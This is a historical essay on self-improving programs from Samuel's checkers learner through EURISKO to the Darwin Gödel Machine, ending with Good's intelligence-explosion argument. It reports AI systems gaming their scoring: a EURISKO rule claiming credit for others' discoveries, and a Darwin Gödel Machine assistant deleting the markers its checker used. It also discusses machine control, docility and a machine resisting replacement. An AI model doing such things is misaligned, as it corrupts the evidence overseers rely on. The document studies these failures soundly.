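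Some of the 38 features were combinations of two simpler ones, such as good mobility without control of the centre. The 27 simple features allowed 1,404 such combinations, far more than the program could use at once.

Samuel supplied all of these features himself. He wanted the program to generate its own, but in 1959 he had found no satisfactory way to do this. Experts used some concepts that he could not define well enough to program. Some of the features he did use had nothing to do with the usual wisdom about checkers, and he had found them more or less by accident. He included many overlapping features, hoping that together they covered everything important.

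The program therefore belongs to the weakest form of self-improvement, parameter adjustment, with some choice of features. It could raise the weight of a feature Samuel had underrated or reverse a sign he had got wrong, but it could not add a feature of the board that was missing from his list or alter the rules that turned delta into new weights. When those rules produced unstable learning, Samuel diagnosed the faults and rewrote the rules.

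Later self-play programs used neural networks, the approach Samuel had set aside, to learn new features. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon learned some of its own features in the early 1990s, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go without handwritten features for judging positions. Self-play systems up to 2026 have generally done the same, although people still choose most of the network's design and the learning procedure.

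### Expert games and signature tables

By 1967 Samuel had moved to Stanford University and changed the program considerably. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* described a faster search, a new way of learning from experts and a replacement for the weighted sum.

The faster search used alpha–beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the choice. In the earlier example, suppose the program has already found that the second move is worth +2. If it then finds that a reply to the first move is worth −4, it can reject the first move without examining the other reply. If the program always examines the best moves first, the number of moves it must consider at each point falls to roughly the square root of the number available. With eight possible moves at each point, looking ten moves ahead would then take about five minutes instead of more than 1,000 hours.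 The program did not always examine the best moves first, so the actual reduction was smaller, but Samuel reported that it could easily reach a factor of a thousand.

The program learned from experts by using about 250,000 positions from recorded games between masters, most of which were draws. It scored every possible move in a position and compared its preference with the master's move. It could process 300 to 600 moves a minute, compared with about one a minute in real games. Credit assignment became easier because the master's choice showed directly which move to prefer. The method assumed that the recorded move was the only good one. This was sometimes false, but Samuel expected the errors to average out over many games.

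A more basic defect of the weighted sum was that it gave a feature the same importance whatever else was on the board, though control of the centre might be valuable only when the back row was safe. Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT, proposed using tables instead. In an early version, each of five features could favour the machine, the opponent or neither, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A "signature table" held a separate value for each combination, so it could represent any interaction among the five features, including exclusive-or.

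A single table for all the features would have been impossibly large. In his main comparison, Samuel divided 27 features among nine tables of three features each. Three further tables combined the results of these nine, and a final table combined the results of the three. The program learned the value of each entry by counting. Suppose that a combination has earned 80 points from positions that masters chose and 20 from positions that they rejected. Its value is then

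(80 − 20) ÷ (80 + 20) = 0.6.

A chosen move earned as many points as there were rejected alternatives, so the points for chosen and rejected moves balanced overall. The tables at all three levels learned from the master's choice in the same way, so Samuel did not have to pass errors back from the last level to the first, which Rosenblatt had been unable to do efficiently.

Samuel measured the results by how often the program scored the master's move above the alternatives, on a scale from −1 to +1. The weighted sum stopped improving at 0.26 after about 50,000 moves, which means it scored 63 per cent of the alternatives below the master's move. The signature tables reached 0.48, or 74 per cent, after about 174,000 moves. In a test of 895 positions, the tables ranked the master's move alone in first place 38 per cent of the time. These figures are for play with almost no look-ahead, and the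 full program agreed with the masters much more often.

Larger tables could represent more interactions but took longer to learn, because the program had to encounter each combination often enough to judge it. Even after 100,000 positions, some entries were empty, and Samuel had to fill them with estimates. He also had to decide which features to group together, with little guidance from his experiments.

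### How strong it became

The program's most famous result was a game it won in 1962 against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. IBM described Nealey as one of the country's foremost players, but Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook won a world championship match in 1994, later found serious mistakes in the game and did not regard Nealey as a master.

A single game, even against a champion, is weak evidence of a program's strength. Samuel also reported six games between the program and Nealey, whom he called the US blind checkers champion. The program drew five and lost one. In 1965 the world champion, Walter Hellman, won all four games he played against it by mail, but it drew one hurried game with him in person. K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, later beat it twice. Samuel acknowledged in 1967 that it still could not outplay the best human players, though it was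 much stronger than he was.

Several masters told Samuel that the program's chief defect was its lack of a consistent strategy, because it treated each position as a new problem. He tried doubling the influence of the groups of features in which each side was strongest, so that the program would pursue the same aims for several moves. The results were disappointing, and he set the idea aside for the time being. He noticed that the masters who beat the program had all asked searching questions about how it worked, while good players who failed to win were usually in awe of it.

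Samuel had made some progress on most of the defects he listed, but none on getting the program to invent its own features. He wrote that this goal was still as far off as it had seemed in 1959.

### The exchange with Norbert Wiener

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took the checkers program as a warning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. Checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning, and he concluded that they escaped their makers' "completely effective control" and showed originality in both their tactics and their weighting of strategy.

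Wiener worried mainly about speed. People might eventually understand any machine, but only long after it had acted. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, he wrote, may go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also expected learning machines to help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could train only on war games, and if the rules for winning did not match what the country really wanted, it might win on points and destroy the nation. If people could not interfere with a machine once it had started, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

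Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he denied that a machine is a genie or has a will, and insisted that, apart from malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He said that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or lesser ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. He argued that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

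The checkers program supports Samuel's view of goals. He chose what counted as winning and fixed the weight on pieces, and learning changed neither. Beating a programmer at checkers is also very different from escaping his control, since Samuel could stop the program, read every weight and restore an earlier set. Wiener's conclusion therefore went further than his example justified.

Samuel's claim that nothing new comes out is true of the program's goal but much less true of its skill. The program beat him with weights derived from its games, and he had not known what those weights should be. His reply also missed much of Wiener's argument, which did not require a machine with a will. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner specified, but the owner specified the wrong thing. Samuel had met a harmless case of this problem when he realised that the program could make its scores agree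 by counting the squares on the board. He corrected the flaw, which was easy in a game with known rules and no consequences beyond the board.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, comments drafted for an edition of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears largely unjustified. He preferred a paper from the early 1950s in which Wiener wrote that the danger of machines came from human stupidity and shortcomings, not from any independent will. In a longer draft, Samuel (1981) wrote that this conclusion was still valid. Wiener's bottle factory is an example of this danger, because its owner gives it a foolish instruction.

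## Programs that rewrite their own instructions, 1958–1984

Samuel's checkers program changed the numbers in its scoring formula but not its instructions. A stored-program computer can overwrite its instructions too, because it keeps them in the same memory as its data. Turing had expected machines to use this ability to improve their own programs. Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, tested a version of the idea in the summer of 1957 on an IBM 704, the model that Samuel used.

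The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* quoted Friedberg's reasoning in January 1958. He argued that there were two ways to get a machine to translate languages or practise a profession. People could reduce these activities to a science so exact that they could tell a machine precisely what to do, or they could develop a machine that did not need precise instructions.

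### Friedberg's learner

Friedberg programmed the 704 to simulate a much simpler computer, which he called Herman. Herman's program had 64 instructions and worked on 64 data locations, each holding one binary digit. Each instruction was a string of 14 binary digits, so there were 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible instructions and about 10²⁷⁰ possible programs. Every string of 14 digits was a valid instruction, so a random change always produced a program that could run.

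Two other simulated devices trained Herman. The Teacher set the input digits, let the program run and checked whether the right answer appeared in an assigned location. The Learner changed the program. Friedberg's first paper on the machine (1958) proposed that it should choose for each location the instruction most often associated with success. It worked roughly as follows:

1. The Learner kept two candidate instructions for each of the 64 locations and used one of them at a time.
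2. After a successful run, every instruction in use gained credit.
3. After a failure, the Learner reviewed one location and could switch to the other candidate if that one had a better record.
4. From time to time it threw out a candidate and put a random instruction in its place.

Friedberg made the tasks as simple as he could. In one, the program had to compute the "both" function of two digits, now usually called AND, and put the result in a particular location. Herman learned to solve some of these tasks, but as Minsky reported in 1961, it took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have taken, with a completely new random program written after every failure.

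Friedberg told the *Crimson* that he had succeeded on the problems but was "not satisfied by the way it came about". He thought he was as close to his ultimate goal as the first person to notice that paper sticks to a comb was to discovering radio.

*Some experiments in machine learning* (1959), a conference paper on ways to speed up the process, calculated how long a slightly harder task would take. Friedberg's machine had made several hundred thousand errors before its first success. If a task has two parts that each take 300,000 tries, and the machine succeeds only when both are right, the whole task takes 300,000², or 90 billion, tries. The paper estimated that this would require perhaps a million hours of computer time. If the machine could solve the parts separately, 600,000 tries would be enough.

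### The mesa problem

Minsky blamed part of the failure on what he called the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills of the American Southwest. In many difficult problems, a small change has either no effect on performance or a very large one. A learner that tries to improve in small steps then wanders across a flat area with no information about which way to go.

A three-instruction program for AND shows the effect. The inputs are in locations 1 and 2, and the answer goes in location 3, which starts at 0.

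- Instruction A copies location 1 into location 3.
- Instruction B stops the program if location 2 contains 1.
- Instruction C puts 0 in location 3.

If the second input is 1, the program stops with a copy of the first input as its answer. Otherwise it goes on to C and answers 0. Suppose a learner starts with three blank instructions, which do nothing, and has to fill them in:

| Instructions present | Answers for inputs 00, 10, 01, 11 | Correct answers |
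|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| A | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 3 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| A and B | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 3 |
| A and C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| B and C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4 |

A program that needs three correct instructions scores no better with two of them than with none. If a random instruction has one chance in 1,000 of being the right one for its place, finding all three at once takes a billion tries on average, compared with about 3,000 if the score rose with each correct instruction.

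The table also shows why crediting individual instructions can mislead. A program that always answers 0 is right in three cases out of four, so all its instructions receive credit although they do nothing useful. Instruction A is essential to the solution, but adding it to a blank program does not improve the score. Minsky saw this as a credit assignment problem. Only a group of instructions that work together, such as a subroutine, can properly be credited with a result.

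A learner can do worse than chance because most small changes to a failing program leave it failing in the same way. Often the changed instruction never runs. If 99 changes in 100 have no effect, the learner makes only one new attempt in every 100 tests, while generating a completely new random program each time would at least make every test a new attempt.

Friedberg continued the work with two colleagues at IBM. In the second part of *A Learning Machine* (Friedberg, Dunham and North, 1959), they changed how the machine generated programs and scored instructions, and sometimes gave it a few useful instructions to start with. The machine then did only a little worse than chance. Machines without the scoring mechanism generally performed less well, and the three researchers concluded that scoring individual instructions could help a machine to learn.

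Minsky disagreed. He thought each improvement had merely made the search more random, with larger steps from one program to the next, and so brought its performance closer to that of pure chance. He wanted the machine to beat chance before anyone claimed that its learning mechanism worked. The two sides were making different comparisons. Scoring may have helped a search that was otherwise badly designed, but there is no practical reason to use a machine that still does worse than random guessing.

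Friedberg and colleagues had more success when they divided problems into parts and solved the parts in order of difficulty. Minsky pointed out that this demonstration did not use reward. It avoided the mesa problem because people supplied intermediate tasks on which the machine could succeed.

Herman also only partly modified itself. The Learner rewrote Herman's instructions but did not change its own rules. Friedberg had set those, including the scoring rules that he and his colleagues later had to revise.

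### The General Problem Solver's own rules

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon proposed a more deliberate kind of self-improvement. Their General Problem Solver (GPS) compared its current state with its goal, found a difference between them, and looked in a table for a method that reduced that kind of difference. It then repeated the process for any remaining difference.

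Minsky described how it handled a problem in logic. From "S and (not-P implies Q)", the program had to derive "(Q or P) and S":

| Difference it found | Rule from the table | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S is on the wrong side of "and" | "A and B" equals "B and A" | (not-P implies Q) and S |
| "implies" should be "or" | "not-A implies B" equals "A or B" | (P or Q) and S |
| P and Q are in the wrong order | "A or B" equals "B or A" | (Q or P) and S |

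Intermediate goals can greatly reduce searching. Minsky considered a problem that takes 20 steps, with ten choices at each. A blind search might try 10²⁰ paths. Four well-chosen intermediate goals divide the problem into five searches of four steps each, with at most 5 × 10⁴ paths in total.

But GPS could perform only as well as its list of differences allowed. Newell, Shaw and Simon planned to apply GPS to finding a suitable list for each new subject. The program would compare its own list with what a good list should be like, then use methods for revising lists to reduce the difference. Minsky wrote that the idea of a program improving its own methods was old, but that this was perhaps the first specific proposal for doing it.

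If GPS had managed to improve its own list of differences, the better list might have helped it find still better ones, which would have been recursive self-improvement. But GPS needed a second set of differences and methods to judge those lists, and people had to write that set. When George Ernst and Newell published a book in 1969 about applying GPS to eleven kinds of task, people were still preparing the differences for each one.

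### AM, the Automated Mathematician

In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat took up the idea of searching for better rules after writing a program that searched for mathematical concepts. He wrote the program, AM (Automated Mathematician), as his doctoral project at Stanford University. AM began with about 115 concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 heuristics for inventing and judging new ones. It kept a list of possible tasks, each with a number for how interesting it seemed, and worked on the most promising first.

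One of AM's heuristics was to examine the objects for which a function gives an extreme result. When AM applied it to the function that lists a number's divisors, it looked for numbers with very few divisors. Only 1 has a single divisor. The numbers with two are the primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on), and those with three are the squares of primes (4, 9, 25, 49 and so on). AM went on from such findings to well-known statements in number theory, including the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It had no means of proving them.

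AM produced fewer interesting results as it moved further from the set concepts it started with. Its heuristics suited those concepts, and it could not write new heuristics for the concepts it created. Lenat concluded that a discovery program also had to discover heuristics, and he designed EURISKO to do that.

In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna, two researchers in Britain, questioned how much AM had really discovered. Lenat had described the program as general heuristics working through a simple list of tasks. Ritchie and Hanna compared this description with the rules printed in his thesis and found that the two did not match. Some rules contained vague operations that the thesis did not explain, and others seemed designed to produce one particular discovery. A reader could not tell from the thesis how AM had taken several of its most important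 steps.

A rule that amounts to "now invent numbers" leaves very little for the program to discover. *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko*, a blog post, partly defends Lenat by attributing some of the later criticism to his decision to describe AM in informal pseudocode, a mixture of English and programming notation. But Lenat was responsible for that decision, and nobody else could check his claims properly without the program itself.

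### How EURISKO changed its heuristics

EURISKO treated a heuristic as one more concept, which other heuristics could examine and alter. Lenat explained the design in *Nature of Heuristics III* (1983). Every concept was a collection of named entries, called slots. For a heuristic, separate slots held the conditions for using it, the actions it took, a record of its results and a number for its worth. A typical heuristic for improving other heuristics looked roughly like this:

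| Slot | Contents |
|---|---|
| Possibly relevant if | The program has already used the heuristic under examination |
| Really relevant if | A few of its results were good, but more than four-fifths were bad |
| Action | Put the task of making more specialised versions on the list |
| Worth | A number up to about 1,000 |

Suppose a heuristic has led to one good result and nine bad ones. Under the rule in the table, EURISKO creates versions with narrower conditions, one of which may keep the good result and avoid most of the bad ones. Each new version receives its own worth and competes for the program's time. When a concept proves valuable, the heuristics that helped create it gain worth. The rule can also apply to itself, because its own results are recorded in the same form.

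EURISKO could change how it stored its knowledge. It kept some slots in memory and calculated others from these whenever a rule needed them. Rules accessed both kinds in the same way, so the program could switch a slot from one kind to the other without breaking the rules that used it. If rules often used the list of every category to which a concept belonged, for example, the program could store that list instead of recalculating it each time.

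EURISKO modified itself in a much fuller sense than Friedberg's system did, because the heuristics it changed included the ones that made the changes. A wiki page on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, calls it one of the first recursively self-improving systems. That is a fair description of the design, but it does not establish that EURISKO steadily became better at improving itself.

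### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO became famous for designing fleets of spaceships for the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament of *Traveller*, a science-fiction role-playing game. Each player in the tournament designs a fleet within a fixed budget, following long and complicated rules, and sends it to fight other fleets. EURISKO simulated battles between designs, changed the fleets based on the results and looked for general lessons. One lesson was to choose a value just short of the most extreme the rules allowed.

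Most players in 1981 brought about twenty large ships. Lenat entered a fleet of 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and carrying many small weapons, and won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to make a fleet's mobility more important. EURISKO's strategy under the new rules was to destroy its own damaged ships so that they could not slow the fleet. Lenat won again with much the same strategy as before. The organisers then said they would abolish the tournament if he won a third time, and he stopped entering.

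These victories are good evidence that the search could find designs that experienced players had missed, but weaker evidence of a machine improving itself. Lenat reviewed the results of the overnight runs and steered the program towards the promising ones. He credited himself with about 60 per cent of the first win and EURISKO with 40 per cent, and wrote that neither could have won alone. The wins also do not show how much of the program's share came from new heuristics, because a search through simulated battles using the old heuristics could have found some of the same designs.

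*Traveller* suited EURISKO because a simulated battle has a clear winner, so the program could test thousands of ideas without a person judging them. In mathematics it had no comparable test, and a concept counted as interesting only if the heuristics rated it so or Lenat judged it so.

### The rule that took credit for others' discoveries

One of the first heuristics EURISKO produced exposed a weakness in the program's scoring method. The heuristic's worth rose almost to the maximum, and Lenat could not see why at first. It was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery.

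The rule had increased its worth without discovering anything, because worth depended on a record that every heuristic could edit. Lenat found this kind of fault hard to prevent because the heuristics could change all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he put there. He eventually set aside a small part of the code that the rest of the program could not modify.

Using a second heuristic, the program concluded that all the heuristics it had written were bad and should be deleted. The second heuristic was one of these, and it did no harm only because the program happened to reach it early in the list and delete it.

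Samuel had prevented a similar problem by fixing one weight in his checkers program. EURISKO needed more protection because it could change how it recorded success as well as the behaviour being measured. Lenat limited its self-modification because a program that can rewrite its own test cannot reliably measure its own improvement.

### Why it worked and why it faded

Lenat and John Seely Brown, a computer scientist at Xerox, answered AM's critics in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). They credited much of AM's success to Lisp, a programming language designed for working with lists and mathematical functions. AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp code and made new concepts by changing this code slightly.

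Their best example is the definition of equal lists. Two lists are equal if their first items are equal and the rest of one list equals the rest of the other, with an empty list equal only to another empty list. AM could generalise this definition by deleting the condition about first items. The lists (a, b) and (c, d) then pass the test, because the program removes one item at a time from each list and empties both together. The lists (a, b) and (c) fail because one runs out first. The deletion changes the test from "equal" to "the same length", which leads easily to the idea of a number.

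A one-step change to a short Lisp definition often produced something a mathematician would recognise, whereas changing one instruction in Herman's code usually did nothing, which was the mesa problem. Lenat and Brown argued that AM worked because useful concepts lay close together in its language, and that it faded because they no longer did. As AM moved away from sets and lists, definitions grew longer and a small change was more likely to produce nonsense.

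Heuristics had the same problem from the start. A heuristic written as ordinary Lisp could run to a page or more, and small random changes to it almost never produced another sensible heuristic. EURISKO's slots divided each heuristic into short pieces with a definite purpose, so changing one piece often produced a different but meaningful rule. But Lenat had designed these slots, and new subjects needed new ones. When EURISKO reached material that its language described badly, it slowed down much as AM had.

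The explanation is convincing partly because it also accounts for Friedberg's failure. It means AM and EURISKO show less about self-improvement than they seem to. If a search succeeds because its language puts good answers close together, much of the intelligence lies in the choice of language, and a person made that choice in both programs. Lenat came to think that EURISKO also lacked general knowledge. In 1984 he began Cyc, a very large collection of common-sense facts and rules, which he originally intended to supply EURISKO with that knowledge.

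### The recovered source code

For forty years few people could check any of this, because Lenat did not release EURISKO's code and later said that he had kept no copy of AM or EURISKO. In his thesis, he had named the files that contained AM and invited readers to "steal" them. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the pseudonymous Lisp programmer White_Flame (2023) reported searching for those names in November 2023 and finding the files in a public archive of old files from Stanford's AI laboratory, together with files for EURISKO and *Traveller*. The archive had kept them behind a password until Lenat died that August.

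AM was small by modern standards. According to the thesis passage that white-flame reproduces in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, it ran on a PDP-10 with 256,000 words of main memory, of which the Lisp system took 140,000. Another 256,000 words held compiled code.

The EURISKO code is dense, with few comments, but it appeared to be complete, and another programmer later ran it on a modern version of Lenat's Lisp system "with almost no changes". A working program of the kind Lenat described therefore did exist. The code does not show whether Lenat or the program deserved the credit for particular results, because these depended on what he did between runs. The recovered version may be an early one. At Xerox, Lenat worked for years from a saved image of his computer's memory, and that image is probably lost.

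Now that the files are available, researchers can test the claims that Ritchie and Hanna could not check. They can run AM without a user to see whether it still reaches prime numbers, or remove a suspiciously specific rule to see which discoveries disappear.

### Schmidhuber's objection and the search for learning methods

In his 1987 thesis, Jürgen Schmidhuber, then a student in Munich, identified EURISKO's dependence on its user as the main obstacle. According to a survey by Ren and colleagues, he emphasised that the user had supplied the judgement. The user had to interpret EURISKO's output and remove the unproductive heuristics by hand, because the program could not reliably decide which of its changes deserved credit. Schmidhuber co-wrote the survey, so this is partly his own account of his early work, but it agrees with Lenat's division of the tournament credit.

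Schmidhuber proposed a system that would evolve its methods of learning as well as its solutions. In ordinary evolutionary search, a fixed procedure randomly changes a population of programs and keeps the best performers. In Schmidhuber's system, the procedures that made the changes would also be programs. A procedure would earn credit when the programs it altered did better at their tasks. Further procedures could alter those procedures in turn, and would earn credit when their changes led to better performance on the original tasks.

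For example, one procedure might change single instructions while another swaps whole subroutines. If the second more often produces programs that solve the task, the system uses it more and makes variations of it. The system has then improved its ability to improve, without a person deciding which kind of change is better. The method is slow because the system must use each procedure to make many programs and test them all before it can judge that procedure, and each additional level multiplies the number of tests. The method also still needs a task with a clear score, which EURISKO had in *Traveller* but not in mathematics.

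In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, an ideal self-rewriting program that would change any part of its own code once it had proved the change would help. Such proofs are far too hard to find for most practical programs.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A system from 2025 keeps the goal but replaces proof with testing. Jenny Zhang, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, and four colleagues described it in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It starts with a simple programming assistant, which consists of a large language model and some ordinary code that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. It then repeats four steps:

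1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier assistants, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent studies records of tasks that it failed and proposes a change.
3. It makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new assistant attempts a set of programming problems and, if it still works, joins the archive with its score.

After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, which consists of real faults in published software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The changes included more precise file-editing tools and a way to make several attempts and choose the best.

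Two further tests separated the causes of the improvement. In the first, the original assistant, rather than its improved successors, made all the changes. The best score on SWE-bench was then 39 per cent, 11 points below the full system's. This suggests that better assistants were also better at redesigning themselves, although most of the gain did not need this. In the second test, the system kept no archive and built only on its latest version, and it reached just 23 per cent. A simple search for higher scores would discard an assistant that scored poorly but had promising descendants, whereas the archive lets the system return to it.

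The system avoids Friedberg's difficulty for two reasons. First, a language model has learned from a vast amount of human code, so it can propose a complete and sensible change, such as a new editing tool, whereas Herman's Learner could only replace one instruction at random. Ren and colleagues consider this the main advance over earlier systems, which had to search through something close to machine code or raw network weights. Second, the test shows partial progress, since an assistant that solves 45 problems scores higher than one that solves 40. Herman's results gave almost no sign of such progress.

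However, EURISKO's problem recurred. In one experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop its assistants from claiming to have used tools when they had not. One assistant got a perfect score without solving the problem, by removing the markers that the researchers' checking program relied on. Like the EURISKO heuristic that signed other rules' discoveries, it had altered the evidence used to judge its success.

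Much of the system stayed fixed, including the language model's weights, the procedure for choosing parents, the problems, and the method of scoring them. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues describe the system as tied to external benchmarks and to criteria that people designed, and they found the same dependence in almost all current systems. Language models that revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds, and their answers often get worse without outside information about what is correct.

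Some later systems address problems that the Darwin Gödel Machine did not. A good score does not guarantee that an assistant will have good descendants. Suppose assistant A solves 50 per cent of the problems and its descendants solve 48 and 49, while assistant B solves 45 but its descendants solve 52 and 55. A search based only on present scores will build on A. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates the value of a whole line of descendants, so it would build on B. This method comes closer to rewarding the ability to improve. The Red Queen Gödel Machine of 2026 also lets the evaluators change along with the assistants, but only in controlled stages, because scores are hard to compare when the test keeps changing.

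## The intelligence explosion in Good and Solomonoff, 1965–1985

The self-modifying programs of this period either stopped improving or needed a person to keep them going. In 1965 I. J. Good argued from a definition, rather than from any such program, that machines would one day design better and better machines. He gave no rate of growth. Ray Solomonoff (1985), an American researcher who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, supplied one in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* and calculated when the growth would become infinite if his equations held.

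### Good's argument

In the 1965 paper that describes his neural network, Good argued in four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

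Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, as long as it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Even if the third step means only that the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can, it should be able to improve on its own design. People produced that design, so a better designer should be able to improve on it unless it was already the best possible. The same reasoning applies to the second machine, and so on.

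Good's definition, however, compared the machine with any one person, but thousands of people would have contributed to designing it. A machine that outdoes each of them separately might still achieve less than all of them together. Solomonoff later addressed this by treating a machine equal to one person and a machine equal to a whole scientific community as separate milestones.

### What the explosion assumes

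Even if every machine designs a better one, the gains may shrink. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100 on some scale, the second adds 50, and each later machine adds half as much as the one before. The series runs 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and never reaches 200. Every machine is better than its designer, as Good's third step requires, but there is no explosion. If each machine is instead 50% more able than its designer, which Good gave no reason to expect, the series runs 100, 150, 225, 337.5 and passes 5,700 after ten rounds.

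J. S. Hall makes the related point that if people can eventually create an artificial mind equal to their own, that mind should be able to create another at the same level. It does not follow that either people or the machine can improve without limit. Good can reply that his machine starts above the human level, so it will build a machine better than itself. But this advantage supports only the first successor. Each later one requires a further assumption about how hard the next improvement is.

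Good also assumed that materials and experiments would not slow the machines' progress. Suppose a new machine takes six months to design and six months to build and test. If an ultraintelligent designer works 100 times faster, the design takes less than two days, but building and testing still take six months, so the whole process is only about twice as fast.

Finally, the argument assumes that each round does not take much longer than the last. Suppose ability doubles every round, but the rounds take 1, 2, 4 and 8 years because each design is harder than the one before. After 15 years the machines are 16 times as able as at the start, but their ability has grown by the same amount every year, so there has been no explosion.

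These examples show that an intelligence explosion depends on facts about engineering that Good's definition does not include, but they do not show that an explosion is impossible.

### The reply to Bowden

In August 1962 the British physicist B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good took this as evidence that highly intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost.

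He did not explain the figure, but his 1962 essay on the social implications of artificial intelligence suggests his reasoning. Good guessed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Going from the lizard to a human baby would cost many times as much, but going from an ordinary baby to "the baby Newton and better" would add only a small percentage. This is plausible up to Newton's level, because the brains of geniuses are not much bigger than other people's. But an ultraintelligent machine has to far surpass Newton, and there is no brain of that ability from which to estimate the cost.

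Good's notes contain evidence against a simple link between size and intelligence. He cited an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a person, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. He also considered whether a brain above a certain size would have organisational problems it could not overcome, as some businesses and countries do. He wrote that this might explain why genius is allied to madness and why people are not much more intelligent, but he preferred other explanations, such as the difficulty of carrying a larger head.

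For present systems, the effect of doubling the cost depends on how quickly returns diminish. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider a case in which steady gains in capability require exponentially more computing. If each step took ten times as much computing as the last, doubling the budget would buy less than a third of a step. They also consider a case in which capability rises in proportion to computing, and they do not claim to know which case is right.

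Solomonoff had a better answer to Bowden. He pointed out that training the first very intelligent machine would cost a great deal, but training the second would cost very little, because its owner could copy the first one's memory, whereas each new human brain has to learn from the beginning. A machine with ordinary abilities could therefore be worth building, even if spending twice as much on it did not make it ultraintelligent.

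### "Docile enough"

Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. His conclusion holds only if the machine is docile, and he offered no method for making it so. The condition is also circular, because people are to learn how to control the machine by asking it, but they can rely on its answer only if it is already honest and willing to help.

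In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist and game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) finds a similar difficulty in current plans to have AI systems research how to make later systems safe. He argues that if people hand over all of this research, the last part they do themselves is the system that takes it over, and they have to get that system right without its help. He doubts that they can do so while they lack a clear picture of what might go wrong.

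Good considered machines with interests of their own. He mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that this need not stop progress, because the machine could keep its job and gradually improve itself out of all recognition by acquiring new equipment. An intelligence explosion remains possible on this account, but docility becomes harder to achieve, since people would not want a machine that disobeys them to keep its job to grow more capable.

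In 1962 Good had proposed that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, so that rival machines could not come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into one. But this would leave people with no second machine to check the first.

### How Good arrived at the argument, and his forecasts

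Good had been working towards the idea since at least 1951. The web page *recursive self-improvement* quotes his review that year of a book by the British computing pioneer Douglas Hartree. In it, he wrote that a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to his superior when it "could do its own programming". He did not yet describe what would happen after that.

Good made the idea more precise in the 1959 report on perceptrons, where he defined learning as changing a procedure, in the light of experience, in a way that tends to improve it. He called the method for making these changes a procedure of type II. Improving this method is learning of type II, and the series can continue. Samuel's checkers program, for example, would have needed learning of type II to improve its own method of adjusting weights. Good conjectured that successive layers of the brain's cortex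 correspond to some extent to higher and higher types of learning.

By 1962 Good had added the idea of an explosion. People would build a machine at or above the level of the young Newton, educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. This would lead to an "explosive development in science", by which he meant progress far faster than science had ever made. He expected major advances every month in medicine and information retrieval.

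This claim differs from the one he made in 1965 about an intelligence explosion, which requires the machines to keep improving. Science could advance explosively with a thousand copies of one excellent machine, even if none of them could design a better one.

The 1962 essay was also more cautious. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. If there was a ceiling, machines might search for information brilliantly, translate languages, and write music and poetry at great speed, but without inspiration by the standards of gifted people. In that case, he looked to specially bred men and women to produce the explosion. In a note after the essay, an editor added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research,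 but the point applies to any subject in which experiments are slow or good clues are rare.

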